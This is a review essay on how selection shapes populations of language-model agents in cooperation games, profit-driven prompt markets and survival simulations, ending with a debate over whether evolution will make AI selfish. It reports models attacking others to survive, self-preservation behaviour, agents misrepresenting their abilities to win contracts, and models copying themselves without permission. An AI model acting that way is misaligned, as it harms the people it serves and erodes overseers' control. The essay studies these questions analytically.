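Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility themselves. Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, whereas GPT-4o's were often less so. The evidence for selection is weaker. Selection favoured more generous agents in six generations of Claude's best run, about as many as chance would produce, and in two generations of GPT-4o's best run.

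The tenth-generation rules make generosity profitable, so selection could have favoured it once those rules were common. But the model may have written such rules even without selection. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) point out that the design cannot separate these two explanations, and they include a condition without selection in their own experiment.

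### Users who copy a model and an attitude

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reused the method of the group's earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment, in which a model writes a strategy once and a program plays it. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for strategies that were either "collective" or "selfish", using four synonyms for each attitude. Each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude for every game.

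The programs played three games of 20 rounds in groups of 4 or 64. In every round, each player cooperated or defected, then learned only how many others had cooperated.

| Game | Cooperating | Defecting | Best outcome for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | Pays 1 unit into a fund, which doubles and is shared equally | Keeps the unit | Everyone cooperates |
| Collective risk | Gives up 1 unit to prevent a disaster | Keeps the unit | Exactly half cooperate, which is enough to earn everyone 2 units |
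| Shared resource | Harvests lightly | Harvests twice as much | Everyone cooperates until the last round, then harvests heavily |

The population had 512 simulated users, each with a model and an attitude. In each generation, a user played four games in random groups and then compared its earnings with a random peer's. It was slightly more likely than not to copy a peer who had earned more. For example, if the peer's advantage was a tenth of the possible range, the chance of copying was 52.5%. Rare mutations changed a user's model or attitude. Each run lasted 2,000 generations, and Willis and colleagues averaged the last 100 generations over 100 runs.

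As in the earlier experiment, an especially good program could not spread, because a user who copied a peer drew a new program at random from the set for the peer's model and attitude. Selection acted on a disposition set by the model's training and one word in the prompt. The programs responded to what happened in a game, but their rules were fixed before the game started. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, by Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, agents harvesting a shared resource instead read about their peers' results and adjusted their play as they went.

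The table gives the final share of selfish users and the groups' welfare, on a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Selfish, groups of 4 | Selfish, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 60% | 89% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 82% | 91% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 44% | 81% | 91% | 15% |

The 23% is no better than the other two low figures. In the collective-risk game, a group of 64 in which nobody contributes has a welfare of 24%, because welfare is measured relative to the worst possible outcome, which is to miss the target by one contribution and waste all the others.

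In large groups, selfish GPT-5.4 Mini was the most common setting in the public-good game (65% of users) and the collective-risk game (80%). A representative program of this type from the public-good game defects in the first round. It cooperates only after at least half of its opponents have cooperated for two rounds in a row, and it defects permanently after two consecutive rounds in which fewer than half cooperate. A group of such programs never begins to cooperate. Yet in Zúñiga Bolívar's two-player experiment, aggressive programs from the same model rarely took over when the population started evenly divided and there was no noise.

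### Why large groups did worse

In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, a player can punish a defector by defecting in return, but in a group the only way to punish a defector is to stop cooperating with everyone.

This can still work in a group of four. Suppose the other three cooperate only as long as all their opponents do, which is roughly how Gemini's collective programs play the public-good game. A player that defects gains half a unit in that round, but once the others stop contributing it earns 1 unit a round instead of 2. In a group of 64 where players cooperate as long as half the others do, a single defection changes nobody's behaviour.

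Defecting is also more tempting in the larger group. The fund doubles every contribution whatever the group's size, so a contributor gets back 1/2 of each unit in a group of four but only 1/32 in a group of 64. The experiment does not separate this effect from the difficulty of punishing anyone.

Willis and colleagues think group selection probably explains the better results in small groups. If 40% of users are collective, about 18% of random groups of four are at least three quarters collective, compared with fewer than one in ten million groups of 64. Small groups that happen to be cooperative can earn more than the rest, and other users then copy their members.

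Chance clusters of cooperators only partly explain the success of collective users. With random grouping, a player that always contributes meets the same mix of partners as one that never does, and in a group of four it earns half a unit less per round. Lucky groupings can favour collective users only if their programs respond to one another, so that cooperation lasts in cooperative groups and stops elsewhere. When Willis and colleagues increased the number of games per generation from four to 16, which evens out luck in the groupings, the results hardly changed. Conditional cooperation and the lower cost of contributing therefore seem more important than chance clusters.

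A selfish majority can still produce a good outcome. In the shared-resource game with groups of four, when users responded more strongly to differences in earnings, 87% of them ended up with selfish Gemini, but welfare was 94%. Gemini's selfish programs cooperated enough to preserve the resource. In groups of 64, the same change reduced welfare to 8%.

Comparing only two group sizes also gives little information about where the change happens. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, 2026) reports that interaction can magnify or even overturn individual models' biases, and that these effects do not grow in proportion to group size.

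### Whether the agents respond to the stakes

Members of a population may cooperate because they judge that it pays, or because they do so by default. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, used another collective-risk game to tell these apart, this time with the models choosing every move themselves.

Six players have 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120, there is a known risk that everyone loses their remaining units. If every player contributes an equal share of the target, each keeps 20 units. If nobody contributes, each player keeps all 40 units unless the loss occurs. On average, the group therefore does best by contributing nothing when the risk is below 50% and by exactly meeting the target when it is above.

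Four of the five models contributed about 20 units per player at every positive level of risk. The table shows average contributions with the ordinary prompt and with one reworded to say that only the player's own final cash mattered.

| | Best for the group | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.20 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk, ordinary prompt | 0 | 0.0 | 20.9 | 20.0 | 37.4 | 18.0 |
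| No risk, own cash only | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 36.7 | 4.8 |
| 10% risk, own cash only | 0 | 7.7 | 19.8 | 20.2 | 36.7 | 6.4 |
| 90% risk, own cash only | 20 | 20.1 | 20.2 | 20.0 | 38.7 | 10.1 |

The first row is the clearest evidence of a default, because a contribution helps nobody when the risk is zero, while a very cautious player might still contribute when it is 10%. Stating the goal mostly corrected this, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then raised its contribution from a low level at low risk to a full share at high risk.

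In separate calls, Huynh and colleagues asked the models which of the two plans would earn more on average. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers when the risk changed, but their contributions in the game stayed almost the same, so a lack of knowledge does not always explain how the models played.

The models did respond to other players. When Huynh and colleagues put one model in a group with five scripted partners, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok, and the risk explained very little. But the responses were far from optimal. Qwen and Grok kept contributing more than 11 units per game after their partners had refused to contribute and the target could no longer be reached.

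*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found more adaptation in a donation game where agents could gossip about one another. Reasoning models withheld help when nobody else would hear of it and helped when a good reputation was worth having. Chat models often cooperated too much, though not all did. With no gossip and no chance of meeting the same partner again, GPT-4o Mini donated 36% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat and Llama 4 Maverick never donated. The fixed defaults in the collective-risk game may therefore be common among cheaper models but not typical of all language models.

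### Comparing players within a group or across groups

Huynh and colleagues also calculated which model would spread if players copied those who earned more. They kept the game at six players and varied the population size.

With a population of six, everyone plays in the same game, so whoever contributes less always has a higher expected payoff. Selection favoured Qwen, which typically contributed 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the last. At 90% risk, groups selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when the model was chosen at random.

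With a population of 30, players could also copy members of other groups, and at moderate and high risk selection favoured Gemini, which contributed exactly its share. Qwen's small advantage inside its own group matters much less once players can see other groups' results. If a group misses the target at 90% risk, a player that contributed 18 units expects to keep 2.2, while a groupmate that contributed 20 expects to keep 2. In a successful group, a player that contributed 20 keeps 20.

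A larger population helped cooperation here, while larger groups harmed it in Willis and colleagues' experiment. These findings are compatible because a larger population adds other groups to compare with, while a larger group makes each member's choice matter less.

Selection can also act on whole groups. Huynh and colleagues cite a June 2026 experiment by Luis Celiktemel and others in which prompts evolved towards defection when individuals competed but stayed prosocial when groups competed.

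In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) studied competition between groups without any selection. Six copies of a model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas either as individuals, as two teams of three that played only each other, or as two teams whose members also played their teammates. The table gives the share of cooperative moves.

| Model | Individuals | Teams, rivals only | Teams, rivals and teammates |
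|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the third arrangement, mainly with their own teammates. They also cooperated more in the first round of a match, before they had information about the opponent's team. Tonini and Galke take this as evidence that rivalry between groups, combined with repeated play, promotes cooperation even with strangers.

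A simpler explanation is that the models were following their instructions. Individuals were told to seek the highest personal score, while players in the third arrangement were told to seek the highest group score as well. Following those instructions would lead a model to cooperate more with its teammates, whether or not there was a rival team to beat. Two of each player's five opponents in that arrangement were teammates, so an unknown opponent had a good chance of being one.

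## Language-model agents under bankruptcy and starvation

The agents in the previous experiments were given the rules and a goal, so their populations could have changed either because of selection or because the models reasoned about what to do. Pilgrim and colleagues ruled out the second explanation by not telling their agents how the agents earned money.

### A market for arithmetic

Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the instructions given to a model before a user's message. In each round, every agent answered the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and never learned whether an answer was right, what it had earned or that they could go bankrupt.

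Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer then cost 500. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost 1. An agent left the market when its balance fell below zero. To replace it, the software picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and asked Claude to rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". Claude wasn't given the payment rule either.

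To break even, an agent had to get 80% of its answers right in the accuracy market, or average no more than 100 tokens per answer in the token market. At the start, the average agent lost more than 200 units a round in both markets, enough to bankrupt it in about five rounds.

Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times. They also ran a control without payments, in which the software replaced two randomly chosen agents each round with rewritten copies of prompts picked at random. The last row of the table follows from the other two rows and the payment rules.

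| First round → last round | Accuracy market | Token market | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Average profit per agent | −215 → +70 | −209 → −60 | none |

Late in the accuracy market, the prompts contained phrases such as "Work through each problem step by step" and "Double-check your calculations". In the token market, they included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

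### What the control reveals

The control shows how much rewriting alone can change a population, which Vallinder and Hughes's donation game could not. Accuracy in the control rose by 29 percentage points, perhaps because Claude tended to make prompts more elaborate, though the rise may have been chance. It would be significant if it were the only test (p = 0.039), but not after correction for the paper's 12 tests (p = 0.117).

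If the drift is real, comparing the first and last rounds is misleading. Accuracy rose by 57 points in the accuracy market and fell by 27 in the token market, which makes selection look stronger in the accuracy market. Comparing final accuracy with the control's 67% suggests the opposite, because the accuracy market finished 27 points above the control and the token market finished 57 points below it.

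The control is a better comparison for the token market than for the accuracy market. The control and the token market each replaced about two agents a round, while the accuracy market replaced only 0.74. Drift was therefore probably smaller in the accuracy market than in the control, and selection probably contributed more than 27 points there.

Pilgrim and colleagues compare the final rounds with the control and attribute three of the four changes in the markets to selection. The exception is the longer answers in the accuracy market, because 443 tokens is not significantly more than 383.

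Ancestry also shows how strong selection was. In the last round of the control, an average of 6.7 of the 20 original prompts still had descendants. In the token market, which replaced agents at the same rate, the average was only 1.3. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every remaining prompt descended from a single original prompt.

### Correlated traits

Right and wrong answers earned the same amount in the token market, so selection did not act on accuracy directly. Accuracy fell because it was tied to answer length. Biologists call these correlated traits, meaning that they share a cause and so change together under selection. Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and 0.78 within the control, so selection did not create the correlation.

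The shared cause is that Claude could work through a long multiplication only by writing the steps in its answer, because Pilgrim and colleagues had switched off its extended thinking. In the token market, an agent that wrote 400 tokens lost 300 units a round, while one that guessed in 60 tokens gained 40.

The researchers chose the task because this link was already well known, and they adjusted some settings after a pilot. The experiment therefore shows that charging for one trait can ruin another, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real markets. Customers who checked their answers would soon stop paying a service that was right 10% of the time. The risk is greater for work that buyers can't easily check.

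An explicit optimizer that knew the token rule would have immediately submitted an arbitrary number without doing any work. Bankruptcy and copying moved the population towards that behaviour, although no agent knew the rule, compared payoffs or pursued profit. The shift was incomplete after 25 rounds, since the average agent was still losing 60 units a round, although newcomers with wordy prompts may account for some of that loss.

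### Agents that know they can die

Other researchers have put language models in simulated worlds where the agents are told what can kill them. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) uses a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of simple agents gathering food on a grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and gains 50 when it finds food. The researchers gave the agents no goal in the prompt, but told them that they "die" if their energy drops below zero and that they could "attack and kill" others for their energy.

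Where food was plentiful, agents running GPT-4o mini foraged and reproduced without being told to, although each offspring used up 150 units. Their population grew exponentially over 200 steps. Longer runs used several models, limited the population to 60 agents, and let agents share or attack. GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally. GPT-4.1 mini kept trying to reproduce but rarely shared.

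The highest attack rates come from a much smaller test, in which two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and there was no food. Masumori and Ikegami repeated the test with one sentence added to the prompt, telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing | Trials with an attack, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
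| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per setting. The averages and spreads that Masumori and Ikegami report for sharing also fit that number. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the ordinary prompt and one of six with the "game" prompt. A difference at least that large would occur about 8% of the time even if the extra sentence had no effect.

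### A survival instinct or a familiar story

Masumori and Ikegami call these results evidence of genuine survival instincts, which they think the models absorbed from human writing. A simpler reading is that the models reproduce what starving people do in their training text. Both explanations trace the behavior to human writing, but they differ over whether a model has a lasting aim to survive or continues whatever kind of scene the prompt describes.

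A lasting aim to survive should show up in different situations, and for most of these models it did not. Five of the eight never attacked. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials, but in another test it walked into poison every time. Agents in that test had to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps and were warned that they would "die soon" if they stepped on the poison in between. Gemini's choices could be coherent if it values following instructions more than surviving, but then survival would not be an overriding drive.

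Three other models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, always went north when the path was safe but in only a third of trials when it was poisoned. Masumori and Ikegami see this as self-preservation overriding the task. But an agent whose only goal was the treasure would also have reason to stay alive. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell making this argument: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." The models that always entered the poison got only about half as far north as on the safe path, so they probably died before reaching the treasure. If so, the others would not have reached it by entering either.

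GPT-4o's response to the word "game" is harder to interpret, and six trials per prompt are too few to settle why it attacked less. The agent would run out of energy at the same rate under either prompt, so an agent trying to survive in the simulation had the same reason to attack. Masumori and Ikegami argue that GPT-4o attacked less because a game did not seem to threaten its survival, which would make the original attacks a sign of real instinct.

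In the two-agent test, attacking was also the only way for an agent to gain energy without relying on the other's generosity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) raises a similar problem with another test of self-preservation. If a model can preserve its goal only through a harmful act, it may just be solving the problem it was given. The review finds weak positive evidence for self-preservation in two studies, but says that role-playing and instruction-following could still explain it.

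Two studies of single models explain self-preserving behaviour differently. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reports that longer prompts increased self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, and interprets this language as recombined human talk about survival. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) links risky behaviour under threat to a pattern in a model's internal activity that represents a self-preserving personality, and suggests that developers could use the pattern to detect and reduce such behaviour. A model could have learned this personality from stories and still act on it, so attributing the attacks to imitation doesn't make them harmless.

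### Attacks and hunger

If a drive to survive causes attacks, agents might be expected to attack more as food becomes scarcer. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, varied how much food each agent used up per turn. Sixteen agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet shared a nine-by-nine grid, where they could gather food, move, trade, rest, train or attack. The table shows the results for each rate of food use.

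| Food used per turn | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks, as a share of all actions | 11.7% | 11.7% | 14.6% | 12.7% | 9.5% |
| Completed trades | 11 | 12 | 29 | 16 | 8 |
| Survivors | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Attacks stayed between 9% and 15% of actions however hungry the agents were. An attack cost a token, the world's second currency, and injured the target. The rules list no food for the attacker, so attacking could help mainly by removing a competitor. The prompt placed agents "in a survival arena", which may have encouraged fighting at every level of hunger.

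Pasichnyk emphasizes that trade peaked at a moderate level of pressure, and compares this to a psychological law that people perform best under moderate stress. The peak comes from one game. Only the lowest pressure level had a second game, in which the agents made 12 trades.

In another game, agents competed for mates. Eight "providers" could propose reproduction to eight "choosers", who decided whether to accept. Each agent used 2 units of food per turn, the same as at the lowest level in the table. No agent attacked another in 40 turns. The agents made 17 attempts to reproduce and had three offspring, and 12 of the 19 agents were alive at the end.

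Pasichnyk concludes from a single game that competing for mates eliminates aggression. That game had a smaller grid, different software, and new options to send messages and reproduce. In the other games where agents used up 2 units of food per turn, the number of attacks ranged from 10 to 85 per game. The result might come from the mating rules, from giving agents something else to do, or from chance.

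### When dispositions compete

In these survival worlds, every agent in a game ran the same model with the same general instructions, so selection could not change how agents made decisions.

In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) let dispositions compete in a simulated hunter-gatherer society. They instructed each agent to maximize survival and reproduction and assigned it one of four moral types. Selfish agents cared only about themselves, and kin-focused agents also cared about relatives. Reciprocal agents cared about others who shared their moral concern, and universal agents cared about everyone. Offspring always inherited their parents' type.

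Across 20 runs in four settings, selection strongly disfavoured selfish agents. The reciprocal and universal types survived most consistently. Agents could rob and fight, so the rules did not force them to cooperate.

The world nevertheless favoured agents that helped one another. Hunting was safer and more successful in groups, and newborns started with so little health that they usually needed food from a parent. Zhou and colleagues defined selfish agents as ones that reproduce but give their offspring no further care, so selfish agents were at a disadvantage from the start. The results show that selection need not favour selfishness even when agents can die, but a different type of agent might win in a world where parental care or group hunting was less necessary.

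### Wild evolution or breeding

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems and tend to make them selfish. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants leave more copies than others, and copies resemble their originals. Hendrycks expects AI to meet all three. He expects companies and governments to adopt the agents that work best against their rivals, and he thinks these agents will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly bound by moral rules.

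In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets these conditions too, and it has produced many obedient and gentle dogs because breeders stop aggressive ones from reproducing. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction and which traits they want. Boudry and Friederich consider AI domesticated because people have so far decided which systems to develop, copy and discard. They add that this does not make AI safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and armies may want lethal machines.

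Market competition complicates the comparison, because it can produce results that no single company wants. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power both became safer in competitive industries, as customers avoided unsafe airlines and governments set standards. They concede that AI has many more uses than a reactor and that its engineers understand its inner workings less well. But breeders could select for the traits they wanted thousands of years before anyone understood genetics.

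The arithmetic markets fit this comparison in one respect. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry counts varying and selecting system prompts as a form of breeding, and Pilgrim and colleagues set the payments and controlled all the copying. Starting from the same prompt, they got careful agents under one payment rule and careless ones under the other. But the token market shows that a breeder who selects for one trait can get another by accident.

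Whether the careless agents were selfish depends on the definition. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system spread at others' expense, whatever the motive. Pilgrim and colleagues see a resemblance to this in agents that kept their costs low while giving useless answers. Boudry and Friederich reserve the word for agents that value their own continued existence unconditionally, so by their definition agents that did not know they could go bankrupt were not selfish. Much of the disagreement over selection therefore concerns two different predictions, about how AI systems will behave and about what they will want.

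### How much control breeders have

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose what to select for and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They worry about both. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its outward behaviour, and that behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry agrees that this carries some risk, but says the same was true of nearly all breeding until recently.

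Boudry and Friederich also disagree with Müller and colleagues about deception. A capable system might work out which traits its selectors want and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich object that a system that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain how selection would make it selfish. Müller and colleagues reply that deception can also emerge from training, and that it could help a system gain the ability to copy itself with variation. They cite experiments in which models copied themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers.

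Boudry answers that a language model in use has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its success does not affect whether it gets copied. Whether success affects copying depends on how people use the model. In Pilgrim and colleagues' markets, an agent's earnings affected whether its prompt was copied, so a prompt that earned money by misleading customers could spread. Pilgrim and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment by Zonghao Ying and others in which agents bidding for contracts rewrote their own instructions. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so.

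Despite these disagreements, both sides want to keep AI from reproducing outside human control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want people to have absolute control over AI reproduction. Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. He had already agreed with Friederich that AI systems competing and reproducing without supervision could become dangerously selfish. The two sides disagree mainly about how close that situation is.

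AI systems that design their successors would differ from both wild animals and breeds under human control. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection still would not be blind, because such systems would choose their successors' traits with foresight. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this process, with deliberate design replacing random mutation. But foresight alone would not favour obedience. Dogs became docile because their breeders wanted docile dogs, whereas an AI system might select its successor for other traits.
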